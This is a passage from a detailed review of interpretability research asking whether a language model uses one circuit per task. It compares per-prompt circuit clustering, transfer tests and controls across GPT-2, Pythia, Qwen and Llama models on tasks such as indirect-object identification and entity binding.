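| Gemma-2 2B | 0.98–1.00 | 0.94–0.99 |

These effects are smaller than the clean split in GPT-2 small suggests. Two ABBA circuits are on average only 2% closer than two circuits picked at random. This is probably partly because the unit is so fine. With 658,944 possible combinations of edge and direction, even similar prompts will rarely match exactly. But wording also matters in GPT-2 small, where some wordings bring circuits closer together than name order does. The split by name order is systematic, but a lot of variation remains within each branch.

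### What changes at head 9.9

A tree shows that circuits differ, but not what effect the difference has. To find out, Franco and colleagues represented each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. They then added up the signals arriving at each head and compared the totals across representatives by cosine similarity.

In GPT-2 small, part of the circuit is the same for both name orders. Head 5.9, for instance, receives nearly identical signals in both. Elsewhere, a different head plays the same role. The destination signals of head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely match those of head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. Head 9.9, the name mover, copies the right name to the output in both circuits, but its incoming signals differ between them, with a cosine similarity that is negative on the destination side and about zero on the source side.

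The BABA representative is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The answer, Kelly, is the second name in the pair. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match.

That wouldn't work for the ABBA representative, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the answer comes first. Some early heads mark "Justin" with more general signals about its place in the sentence's structure, and head 8.6 writes a signal associated with tokens that repeat or mirror something earlier. Head 9.9 again attends where the signals match. If this account is right, GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object by two different cues, one of which is available only when that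 name comes second, and the two clusters differ in how the model finds the answer as well as in the connections between components.

The details are less certain. A language model wrote the labels for the signals and a second model checked them against random text, but Franco and colleagues call such labels "suggestive rather than authoritative". The two representative prompts also differ in more than name order, since one is a single sentence beginning with "While" and the other is two sentences beginning with "Then". Swapping the names within one prompt would be a cleaner comparison.

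### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated IOI into Spanish, French and Portuguese. Including English, they had 800 prompts, covering four wordings and both name orders in each language. They traced these prompts in Gemma-2 2B and in mGPT, a multilingual model.

Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, yet the circuits clustered by language in both models. They also clustered by name order in mGPT, but again not in Gemma. As in the English-only experiment, the circuits use mostly the same components but differ in the signals passed between them.

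The distances between languages also seem to follow linguistic relatedness. For each pair of languages, Franco and colleagues averaged the circuit distance over 142 to 193 matched prompts and compared it with measures from URIEL+, a database of language features. In Gemma, circuit distance correlated strongly with syntactic distance and with genetic distance (how distantly related the languages are by descent), but not significantly with the other four measures they tried.

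These correlations rest on only six pairs of languages, and three of those pairs involve English, the only one of the four languages that isn't Romance. A difference between the English circuits and the rest would be enough to make the correlation with genetic distance high. There are also only 24 ways to shuffle four languages, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below about 0.04. The result would be much stronger with more languages from more families.

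### Template groups in subject-verb agreement

Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a method closer to EAP-IG, which does use corrupted prompts. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by an average slope, which can mislead if the activation changes most where the slope is flat. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change within each step by the slope at that step, a quantity known as conductance. For one activation $a$ and $K$ steps, the score is

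$$
\text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(a^{k+1}-a^k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)
$$

where $M$ is the metric, $x^k$ is the blend of the two prompts at step $k$, and $a^k$ is the activation there.

Suppose one edge's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, while the slopes are 1, 0 and 1. Its real effect on the output is 2/3. A second edge rises by 1 at each step with a constant slope of 1/3, so its effect is 1. Integrated gradients gives the first edge 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11, and the second edge 1, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Conductance gives the correct values, 2/3 and 1.

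Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always gets the order right when the output is a sum of separate branches. A real transformer is more complex, and their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), didn't consistently find more faithful circuits than EAP-IG. Its clearer advantage is that its circuits change less when researchers draw a new sample of prompts.

Wu and colleagues applied CEAP to 1,000 prompts from each of three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. One task was IOI, and another was subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to predict a singular or plural verb to match the subject. The agreement prompts came from 15 sentence constructions, each with a singular and a plural form, for a total of 30 templates. Wu and colleagues compared the prompts using a two-dimensional map of each prompt's edge ranking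 and a grid of the Jaccard similarity between every pair of circuits. They identified the groups by eye, without a clustering algorithm.

For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates in the grid formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. This division is much sharper than any in the IOI distances, and it was measured on a coarser unit.

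The position of the noun that determines the verb's form may explain the two groups. In "The teachers the parent", the next verb has to agree with the last word. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", it has to agree with the second word, so attention heads must carry that information forward. The corrupted prompt changes only the deciding noun, and patching traces only what differs between the original and corrupted prompts. A circuit for the first kind of prompt could therefore begin and end at the final token. If the groups divide this way, the model does an extra computation for the second kind of prompt, although the grammatical rule is the same.

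The results differed on the third task, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a later year. The sentence frame is fixed, and the templates seem to differ only in the tens digit of the first year. Nine of the ten templates formed a continuum in GPT-2 small, so any boundaries drawn between those prompts would be arbitrary.

### Sparse training

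Could training produce a model that uses one circuit per task? The announcement *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* presents models trained so that most of their weights are zero, and describes their circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". Wu and colleagues tested several of these models on closing Python strings with the right kind of quotation mark and on predicting what follows "else" or "elif" in Python. They measured the average Jaccard similarity between circuits for pairs of prompts from different templates, with each circuit containing about 5.2% of all edges.

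| Model | Quotation marks | "else" / "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million non-zero weights is the closest to the dense model in test loss, and its circuits overlap across templates no more than the dense model's do. Among the sparse models, overlap across templates rises as the number of non-zero weights falls, but overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rises, by an amount comparable to the rise for quotation marks. The increase may therefore occur because each remaining weight has to serve more purposes, rather than because the templates are merging into one circuit.

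Wu and colleagues consider these overlaps low, but whether they are depends on the comparison. Two random selections of 5.2% of the edges would have a similarity of about 0.03. At 0.37, two circuits of equal size share more than half their edges. The templates' circuits differ in these models but share a large part, quite unlike the circuits of the two groups for subject-verb agreement.

### Whether to give up on task circuits

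Franco and colleagues therefore make the prompt the unit of analysis. They propose tracing individual prompts, grouping the circuits into families and studying a representative of each family. They also suggest that some of the instability others have reported in EAP-IG circuits comes from mixing prompts that belong to different families. *Query Circuits*, another method from 2026, also traces a circuit for one input, to explain why the model gave that particular answer.

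Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They doubt that a complete circuit for a task can be found, because people can phrase a task in countless ways and any new phrasing might activate a circuit nobody has seen. They call finding one impossible in the abstract on the conference website, but say only that it may be challenging in the longer version of the paper. Their practical worry is that researchers who steer a model by adjusting a circuit can't be sure the change will carry over to phrasings they didn't test. They also regard having several circuits for one task as a flaw in the model. A person can solve every IOI prompt with one procedure (list the names, drop the repeated one, give the other), so in their view a model that uses several circuits has failed to compress what it learned.

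Countless phrasings of a task need not mean countless circuits, which weakens the argument from phrasing. The 30 templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups. If new templates kept falling into one of those groups, two circuits might cover the task well enough for most purposes. In Pythia, however, the IOI circuits clustered by wording, so each new wording could add another cluster. Whether the number of circuits keeps growing with new phrasings probably depends on the model and the task.

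Other evidence suggests that the human label matches something real in the model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that set a task by example with prompts that set it by instruction. It identifies a class of attention heads that represent the task, and reports that on average 73% of them are the same for both styles of prompt. Unrelated tasks often use different heads. These results are compatible with the clusterings, because whole heads are a coarse unit and the comparison uses one set of heads per style, not one per prompt. They suggest that a task's prompts can share core components even when their full circuits differ.

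Wu and colleagues propose that researchers could define a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This definition would help predict where an intervention works. But under it, one task could never cover several circuits, so it can't help judge the labels people already use.

### When the wording itself makes the difference

Some of the grouping may arise only because prompts with different wordings contain different tokens, which a model has to process whether or not they bear on the answer. For example, Franco and colleagues compared Pythia-160M's representative circuits for prompts in which two people "were working at the" store and prompts in which they "were commuting to the" station. The signals matched almost one to one. The main difference was that head 4.5, which responds to the repeated name in both circuits, also acted on the second "to" in the commuting prompt.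 "Commuting to" adds a "to" to the sentence, and the model apparently has to distinguish it from the other one. This is a real difference between the circuits, but it is hardly a second way of finding the indirect object.

ACC++ itself might introduce some of the differences. Its threshold depends on how many tokens precede the destination, so a longer wording gets a lower threshold at the final "to". A lower threshold tends to admit more signals. The ABBA and BABA versions of a prompt have the same words and the same length, so the name-order split in GPT-2 small is better evidence of several circuits than the wording clusters in Pythia.

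A useful control would keep the 15 wordings but remove the task, for example by making a third person the subject of the second clause, as in the "Sally" prompt. If circuits for those prompts formed the same wording clusters, the clusters would have little to do with indirect objects. Even if two circuits still differed after this control, they might carry out the same computation with different wiring. Comparisons between tasks face a related problem, because each task usually has its own wording.

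Transfer tests can show whether a difference in circuits affects behaviour. Wu and colleagues give an example with the two agreement prompts quoted above, whose circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard similarity of 0.13. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. With the circuit from the "senators" prompt, the difference became −0.22, so the wrong forms became more probable. The transfer worked fairly well in the other direction, where the "senators" prompt kept a difference of 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model.

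Rai and colleagues ran such tests more systematically, between variants of a task that differed in features such as complexity. Circuits transferred in fewer than half of the pairs. For some pairs of IOI variants, in all three models they tested, neither variant's circuit worked on the other. They take these two-way failures as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, because a one-way failure could also mean that one variant needs everything the other needs, plus something more.

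## A test on mixed datasets with the labels hidden

These transfer tests are part of a larger project, Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), which is the most direct comparison so far between attribution clusters and task labels. Rai and colleagues mix prompts from several tasks, cluster them with the labels hidden, and check whether the clusters match the original tasks.

Besides IOI, the project uses three tasks. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them ("The coin is in box A, the lamp is in box B. Box A contains the"). In arithmetic, the model adds numbers ("10 + 50 ="). In sequence completion, a list of names repeats and breaks off, and the model has to supply the next name. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, Rai and colleagues left out the tasks it did badly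 on, so GPT-2 has only IOI and sequence completion, and only Llama has all four tasks.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what ordinary circuit discovery does with a dataset known to contain two tasks. They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts at a time, using only additions, only entity binding, or half of each. They kept the top 5% of edges and tested every circuit on 200 new prompts from each task. The faithfulness scores in Llama were as follows.

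| Prompts used to find the circuit | On addition | On entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both and outperforms the entity-binding circuit on entity binding.

This is possible because a budget of 5% gives addition more edges than it needs, which leaves room for most of the entity-binding circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges, which is apparently enough to score 0.92 on addition.

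Other pairs of tasks behaved similarly. Across ten pairs in the three models, no circuit found on a half-and-half mixture scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. In GPT-2, the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Uneven mixtures can work too. Once IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit. Rai and colleagues got the same pattern for this pair when they patched every edge instead of estimating the effects from gradients.

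With EAP, the cruder gradient method, the pattern held for seven of nine pairs, and both exceptions were in Llama. For IOI and entity binding, the single-task circuits already transferred to some extent, so there was little to mix. For addition and entity binding, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Circuit discovery can therefore blend two mechanisms, though it doesn't always, and the faithfulness score doesn't show when this happens. This means high faithfulness on a dataset is no evidence that the model uses one mechanism for all of it.

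### Transfer between variants of one task

Blending could also happen within a single task, not only across two. Rai and colleagues looked for this by building 32 variants of their four tasks. The variants differ in complexity (two or three numbers to add), syntax (active or passive voice), and subject matter (boxes labelled by letter or by colour). They paired variants that differ in only one respect, found a circuit for each, and tested each circuit on the other variant's prompts.

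The test compares the borrowed circuit with the one discovered on the target variant. For a circuit $C^i$ found on variant $i$ and tested on the prompts $D^j$ of variant $j$, the shortfall is

$$
\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C^j, D^j) - f(C^i, D^j)
$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. Some shortfall could come from the choice of test prompts alone, so they estimated a noise floor for each variant by bootstrapping. They drew two new test sets from the variant's 200 test prompts, with replacement, and noted how far apart the variant's own circuit scored on the two. They repeated this 2,000 times, and the floor is the difference that 95% of the repetitions stayed below. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the higher of the two variants' floors.

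The median floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness, ranging from 1.3 to 21.9. They dropped one pair, which had a floor of about 122 points. The full model barely outscored the ablated model on one of that pair's variants, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was close to zero.

The floor is a rather strict guard against unlucky test prompts, because both circuits run on the same prompts and some of the noise cancels out. But it treats each circuit as fixed, even though circuits found on two separate halves of one variant's prompts also differ (their average Jaccard similarity is only 0.58).

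Of the 136 remaining pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. These totals mostly describe entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. In 56 of those, the two variants differ only in which item of an eight-item list the prompt asks about. Of the other pairs, 21 come from IOI, 9 from sequence completion and 5 from arithmetic.

### Why one-way transfer is ambiguous

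One-way transfer is by far the most common result, and it is compatible with both one mechanism and two. Llama's circuit for IOI prompts with three people scores 0.98 on ordinary two-person prompts, higher than the 0.90 scored by the two-person circuit. But the two-person circuit scores only 0.57 on three-person prompts, where the three-person circuit scores 0.98. The simplest explanation is that three-person prompts use the two-person mechanism plus some way of handling the extra name. The model could also have a separate mechanism for three people that happens to work for two.

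A one-way result can also come from a poor circuit. In Qwen, the circuit for entity-binding lists of three items scores 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuit for eight-item lists scores 1.55 on them. With a fixed number of edges, discovery worked badly on the three-item variant and overshot on the eight-item one. A failed transfer from three items to eight may therefore reflect the quality of the three-item circuit more than the model.

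The two name orders of IOI in GPT-2, which Franco and colleagues' tree separated cleanly, count as a one-way pair here. On ABBA prompts, the BABA circuit scores 0.55, nearly as high as the ABBA circuit's 0.59. On BABA prompts, the ABBA circuit scores 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the BABA circuit.

Even a successful transfer doesn't prove that two variants share a mechanism. The test counts only shortfalls, so a circuit from one variant passes on another no matter how far it overshoots the full model's behaviour. In Qwen, the eight-item circuit passes on two-item lists with a score of 1.98, roughly double the full model's behaviour.

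Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced one such overshoot to the ablation. They tested the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 after inserting "Mary was happy" before the second clause of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. A procedure that finds and suppresses the repeated name should fail on this prompt, but the circuit's logit difference was 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the full model. With a third "Mary", the circuit scored 3.17 and the full model 1.23.

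The ablation had cut the paths from every name except the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names. Those heads could mark only John as repeated, so the circuit had to answer "Mary". In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The circuit got the right answer through a mechanism that exists only when the rest of the model is ablated.

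The "filler" IOI variant in the DCD project is almost the same prompt, with "Mary was talking on the phone" in the middle. EAP-IG doesn't tie edges to token positions as the original IOI circuit does, so this exact artefact probably doesn't carry over. But any faithfulness test runs the circuit in an artificial environment, which might itself make a borrowed circuit succeed or fail.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this leads to the wrong choice. They compared circuits of equal size, as the transfer test does, and checked how often each gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the circuit with the lower match rate had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They scored faithfulness by comparing whole output distributions, but the problem also appeared with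 logit differences. The ablation partly caused the problem, since restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 misrankings they had picked out.

In a related experiment with hand-edited circuits, when the score ranked two circuits in the wrong order, they were usually close in quality. Following the score lost an average of one to four percentage points of agreement on the four language-model tasks. Large shortfalls in a transfer test are therefore fairly reliable evidence that a circuit works worse on the other variant, but small ones are not.

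### The seven pairs that fail both ways

A pair that fails both ways is less ambiguous than a pair that fails only one way. Seven pairs fail both ways, as listed below. The scores before the slash are for a variant's own circuit, and those after it are for the borrowed circuit.

| Model | Variants A and B | On A's prompts | On B's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | IOI with names, with letters | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.56 |
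| Llama | IOI with names, with letters | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.78 |
| Qwen | IOI with names, with letters | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.76 |
| Llama | IOI with three people, with filler | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.91 |
| Qwen | Entity binding, items 3 and 8 | 1.08 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.39 |
| Qwen | Entity binding, items 4 and 8 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.63 |
| Llama | Entity binding, items 1 and 8 | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.52 |

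The most consistent case is the change from names to letters, which fails both ways in all three models. In the letter variant, Mary and John become "Person X" and "Person Y", and the prompt ends with "gave a drink to Person". The rule for finding the answer is the same, but the last word is "Person" instead of "to". "Person" also appears several times earlier in the prompt, each time followed by a candidate answer. A model could use that repetition, which is absent from prompts with ordinary names.

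Some of the other failures are marginal. The smaller shortfall exceeds the noise floor by less than one point for items 4 and 8 in Qwen, and by two points or less for the filler pair in Llama and the letter pair in Qwen. Differences of that size could easily come from the ablation or from the sample of prompts used for discovery. For items 3 and 8, one of the two failures depends on the definition of success. The borrowed circuit scores 0.96 on item 3. This counts as a failure because that variant's own circuit scores 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1.

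The seven pairs also share many of their edges, with Jaccard similarities from 0.30 to 0.48, far above chance. So even these pairs look more like overlapping circuits than entirely separate ones.

### How DCD-Cluster groups the prompts

Transfer tests need variants that someone has already defined. DCD is meant to find the groups without them. In principle any way of dividing the prompts can serve as its first stage. The version that Rai and colleagues call DCD-Cluster uses attribution profiles, and goes like this:

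1. Mix about 1,000 prompts, spread evenly over the variants, and set 60% of them aside for discovery. The mixture has six variants of two tasks for GPT-2, eight variants of three tasks for Qwen, and 13 variants of four tasks for Llama.
2. Run EAP-IG on each prompt separately. This gives every prompt its own attribution profile.
3. Reduce each profile to a list of zeros and ones, where the ones mark the smallest set of edges $S_i$ that satisfies

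$$
\sum_{e \in S_i} |s(e; x_i)| \;\geq\; 0.99 \sum_{e \in E} |s(e; x_i)|
$$

4. Compress each list to 20 numbers by principal component analysis.
5. Choose the number of groups, k, and run k-means on the compressed profiles. For mixtures of tasks, k comes from a statistical rule, the gap statistic.
6. Pool the prompts in each group and run EAP-IG on them in the usual way to get one circuit per group.

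The third step determines which prompts count as similar. Suppose a prompt has only five edges with any effect, which hold 60%, 25%, 14.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% of the total. The first three together hold 99.5%, so they become ones and the last two become zeros. This stops a few very strong edges from dominating the comparison. It also discards each edge's share of the total and whether the edge supports the right answer or works against it, so two prompts that use the same edges in different proportions will look alike. Rai and colleagues report similar results when they skip this step, so the step probably doesn't create the groups.

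### Whole tasks separate cleanly

In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from a single task. GPT-2 and Qwen had seven clusters each, and Llama had 11. There were more clusters than tasks, so some tasks split by variant. In GPT-2, IOI prompts with two people, with three people and with letters went into different clusters. In Llama, the three arithmetic variants also went into different clusters. Other clusters combined several variants of one task, most often sequence completion.

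Rai and colleagues found that each cluster's circuit was faithful on prompts from its own task and scored near zero on prompts from the others. For comparison, they divided the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each group. Those circuits worked about equally well on all the tasks. This is what we would expect from the mixing experiment, since every random group contains all the tasks.

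Random groups do surprisingly well on another measure, best-of-k faithfulness, which scores each test prompt by the most faithful of the k circuits. Even a bad grouping can score well because only one of its circuits has to be faithful on each prompt. The first version of the paper used this measure as a main argument for the method, while the revised version uses it only to check that the circuits together cover the test prompts.

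The tasks are fairly easy to separate, so the result is less impressive than it looks. An addition problem and a sentence about Mary and John have almost no words in common, and someone could sort them without looking inside a model. The tasks also have different rules for corrupting a prompt. The corruption changes a repeated name in IOI, the letter of the box in question in entity binding, and the whole sum in arithmetic. These rules alone could give each task its own kind of profile.

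A harder test would use different tasks with nearly the same text. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used prompts of this kind in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* One task asks for the answer to an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3", and another asks the model to write the same expression out in words without calculating it. They ran EAP-IG on 500 prompt pairs for each of ten tasks in five models to find one circuit per named task, but did not cluster individual prompts.

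The circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were especially similar despite the different vocabulary, but those for calculating and spelling out were not, even though the two tasks shared expressions. Arithmetic circuits also did badly on purely linguistic tasks such as subject-verb agreement, and linguistic circuits did badly on arithmetic. This suggests that attribution scores can reflect the task and not just the text. The separation was imperfect, since Llama's spelling-out circuit could calculate reasonably well when it contained the top 2.5% of edges. Kisako and colleagues put this down to surplus edges, because in Qwen3-8B the transfer from spelling out to other tasks shrank when they used the smallest circuit that worked.

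### Variants separate unevenly

The more interesting test is whether the clusters recover the variants within one task, where the prompts have much more in common. For this test, Rai and colleagues set k to the true number of variants because their automatic rule produced too many groups. The algorithm therefore had the number of variants but not the prompts' labels.

| Task | Variants | GPT-2 | Qwen | Llama |
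|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Names or letters | Exact split | Exact split | Exact split |
| IOI | Two people, three people, filler | Three people separate, others mostly | Three people separate, others together | Exact split |
| IOI | ABBA, BABA, passive | Roughly by name order, passive scattered | Passive separate, name orders together | Passive mostly separate, name orders together |
| Entity binding | Letter or colour labels | – | Exact split | Exact split |
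| Entity binding | Item asked about (1 to 8) | – | 1 and 8 separate, middle mixed | 1 and 8 separate, middle mixed |
| Entity binding | List length (2 to 8) | – | Loose | Loose |
| Entity binding | Comma or full stop | – | None | None |
| Arithmetic | Two or three numbers | – | – | Exact split |
| Arithmetic | Symbols or words | – | – | Exact split |
| Arithmetic | Three phrasings | – | – | One separate, two together |
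| Sequence completion | Pattern length (2, 3, 4) | 2 separate, others mixed | None | 2 separate, others mixed |

In two cases the clusters did not follow the variants at all. When some variants separated the items with commas and others with full stops, each cluster held equal numbers of both. In Qwen, the clusters for sequence completion all contained the three pattern lengths in similar proportions. These failures show that a visible change in the text doesn't always produce a new cluster.

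The rough split between ABBA and BABA in GPT-2 somewhat supports the cleaner split that Franco and colleagues found with a quite different method. In Qwen and Llama, the two name orders shared a cluster, so the split may occur only in some models.

An exact split is not always evidence of a different computation. The three-person variant of IOI has its own corruption rule, which replaces two names instead of one, and this may help explain why it separated in every model. In arithmetic, the transfer test gives a more direct reason for doubt. Llama's prompts with two and three numbers split exactly, and their circuits have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.36. Yet both circuits are equally faithful on each variant, scoring 0.93 on two numbers and 0.90 on three, so the difference the clustering found did not affect whether a circuit could do the sum.

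### Entity binding and an outside check

The clusters for list positions can be compared with evidence from a different kind of experiment. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways that models retrieve an item from a list. One example prompt has the list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. A second has the list "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann.

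They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the residual stream at its last token with the one from the second prompt, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. The model's new answer shows what information the replaced vector carried:

- "Jam" means that it carried a position, since Ann is second in the second list and jam is second in the first (the positional mechanism).
- "Ale" means that it carried the name in the question, since Ann goes with ale in the first list (the lexical mechanism).
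- "Pie" means that it pointed directly at the answer from the second prompt (the reflexive mechanism).

With lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it became unreliable and accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour, while the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern across nine models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

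DCD-Cluster's boundaries fell in about the same places. In Llama, one cluster consisted of 74 prompts about item 1, and another held 67 prompts about item 8 and 15 about item 7. The middle positions were mixed. This is probably the best sign that the clusters within a task can reflect a difference in mechanism, because the swapping experiment doesn't use attribution scores. The two projects aren't wholly independent, as Geva is an author of both.

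The match is also incomplete. The first and last items got separate clusters, which is surprising if both rely on position, and in Llama their circuits fail to transfer in either direction. But when Llama's mixture contained all four tasks, prompts about items 1 and 8 did share a cluster. These prompts were close compared with an addition problem but far apart compared with other positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the mechanisms combine within a single prompt, so no division into separate groups could fully represent the middle positions.

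### Random groups as a control

The random groups provide a stricter check on the clusters within a task. For each of the seven pairs that fail both ways, Rai and colleagues scored the clusters' circuits on test prompts from both variants, then did the same with circuits from random groups matched in number and size. If the clustering has recovered two mechanisms, the scores for its circuits should form two blocks, with some circuits faithful only on one variant and others only on the other.

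The clusters gave a clear two-block pattern for four of the seven pairs and a weaker one for a fifth. Random groups gave such a pattern for two pairs. For the other variant pairs, clustering did not consistently beat chance.

Clustering's advantage of five to two is small. If it were no better than random grouping, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in seven (p = 0.14, one-sided Fisher's exact test). The test also assumes that the seven pairs are independent, but three of them are the same change of wording in different models, and the other three from entity binding all involve item 8. It is also a little surprising that random groups showed the pattern at all, since each should contain a mixture of both variants. Perhaps the mixtures in small groups were uneven enough to make some circuits favour one variant.

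These seven are also the pairs on which clustering was most likely to produce two clean blocks. For example, it separated names from letters exactly in all three models, so the cluster circuits are practically the variant circuits. Rai and colleagues had already found that those don't transfer, which made two blocks almost guaranteed. When a pair does transfer in one or both directions, at least one variant's circuit works on both kinds of prompt, so two clean blocks are unlikely even if the clustering recovers the variants perfectly. The poor result on the other pairs is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that the clustering's groups usually have separate mechanisms than against the clustering itself.

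*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general case for controls like this one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing any explanation against the null hypothesis that it arose from random computation. The researcher applies the same method to many randomised versions and counts how often one of them does as well as the real thing. With $B$ randomised versions, the p-value is

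$$
\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \geq T\}}{1 + B}
$$

where $T$ measures how well the explanation fits and $T_{\text{null}}^{(b)}$ is the same measure for version $b$. For DCD-Cluster, $T$ could be how sharply the scores divide into two blocks, and each randomised version would be a new random grouping. At least 19 of them are necessary to get a p-value as low as 0.05.

Another proposed control is to randomise the model's weights. This would suit the result for whole tasks. Random groups can't test that result properly, because any sensible grouping of such different texts would beat them. If profiles from a model with random weights also separated additions from sentences about Mary and John, the separation would depend little on what the model had learned.

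### Clusters as hypotheses

The first version of the paper presented DCD as discovering circuits with distinct mechanisms. In the revised version, Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms that need separate tests, which is a fair reading of their results. Any errors in the attribution scores carry over into the clusters. The clusters also come without descriptions, so someone still has to read a cluster's prompts or study its circuit to work out what the prompts have in common. There is also no good way yet to decide which cluster a new prompt belongs to, which makes it hard to predict which circuit should explain it.

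For entity binding, a natural next test would be to apply the swapping experiment to prompts from each cluster and see whether the answer follows the position, the name in the question or the direct pointer. If two clusters gave the same mixture of answers, they would probably differ in wiring or wording rather than in how the model finds the item.

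## The case that different circuits can carry out one computation

Two groups of prompts can have different circuits even if the model handles both in the same way. Makou and colleagues make the strongest case for this. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words in the prompts were, but the circuits still differed between groups. Yet they found almost no sign that the model computed anything different.

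The experimenters grouped by word frequency instead of using a clustering algorithm. Their result still matters for clustering, because treating two clusters as two mechanisms assumes that different structures carry out different computations. If that assumption fails for groups the experimenters chose, it can also fail for groups an algorithm finds.

### Copying common and rare words

The task is literal sequence copying, which follows the same rule whatever the words are. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target word. A shortened prompt might be "river coat lamp moon desk river coat lamp", which the model should continue with "moon".

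Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands (low, medium, high and very high) by how often they occur in The Pile, the Pythia models' training data. Each band spanned about a 3.5-fold range of frequency. All the words were lower-case single tokens, and every band had the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew three fresh sets of prompts per condition and extracted a circuit from each set, which gave 75 circuits.

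They used ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and permanently deletes an edge if patching it changes the model's output by less than a threshold. The threshold was the same for all five conditions within a model. The corrupted prompts had random words in place of the five repeated words.

The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest did so only 30% to 67% of the time, so its results are harder to interpret.

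### How much the circuits differ

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy of full circuit | Accuracy of universal core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The overlaps are average Jaccard similarities, and the universal core is the set of edges that appear in all five conditions. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, by a small but statistically reliable margin. But most of the variation is unrelated to frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band differed almost as much as two from different bands.

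Two other results, taken alone, might also suggest specialization, with the model having extra machinery for rare words. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common words. They also transferred better. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, compared with 71.7% in the other direction.

### What the differing edges contribute

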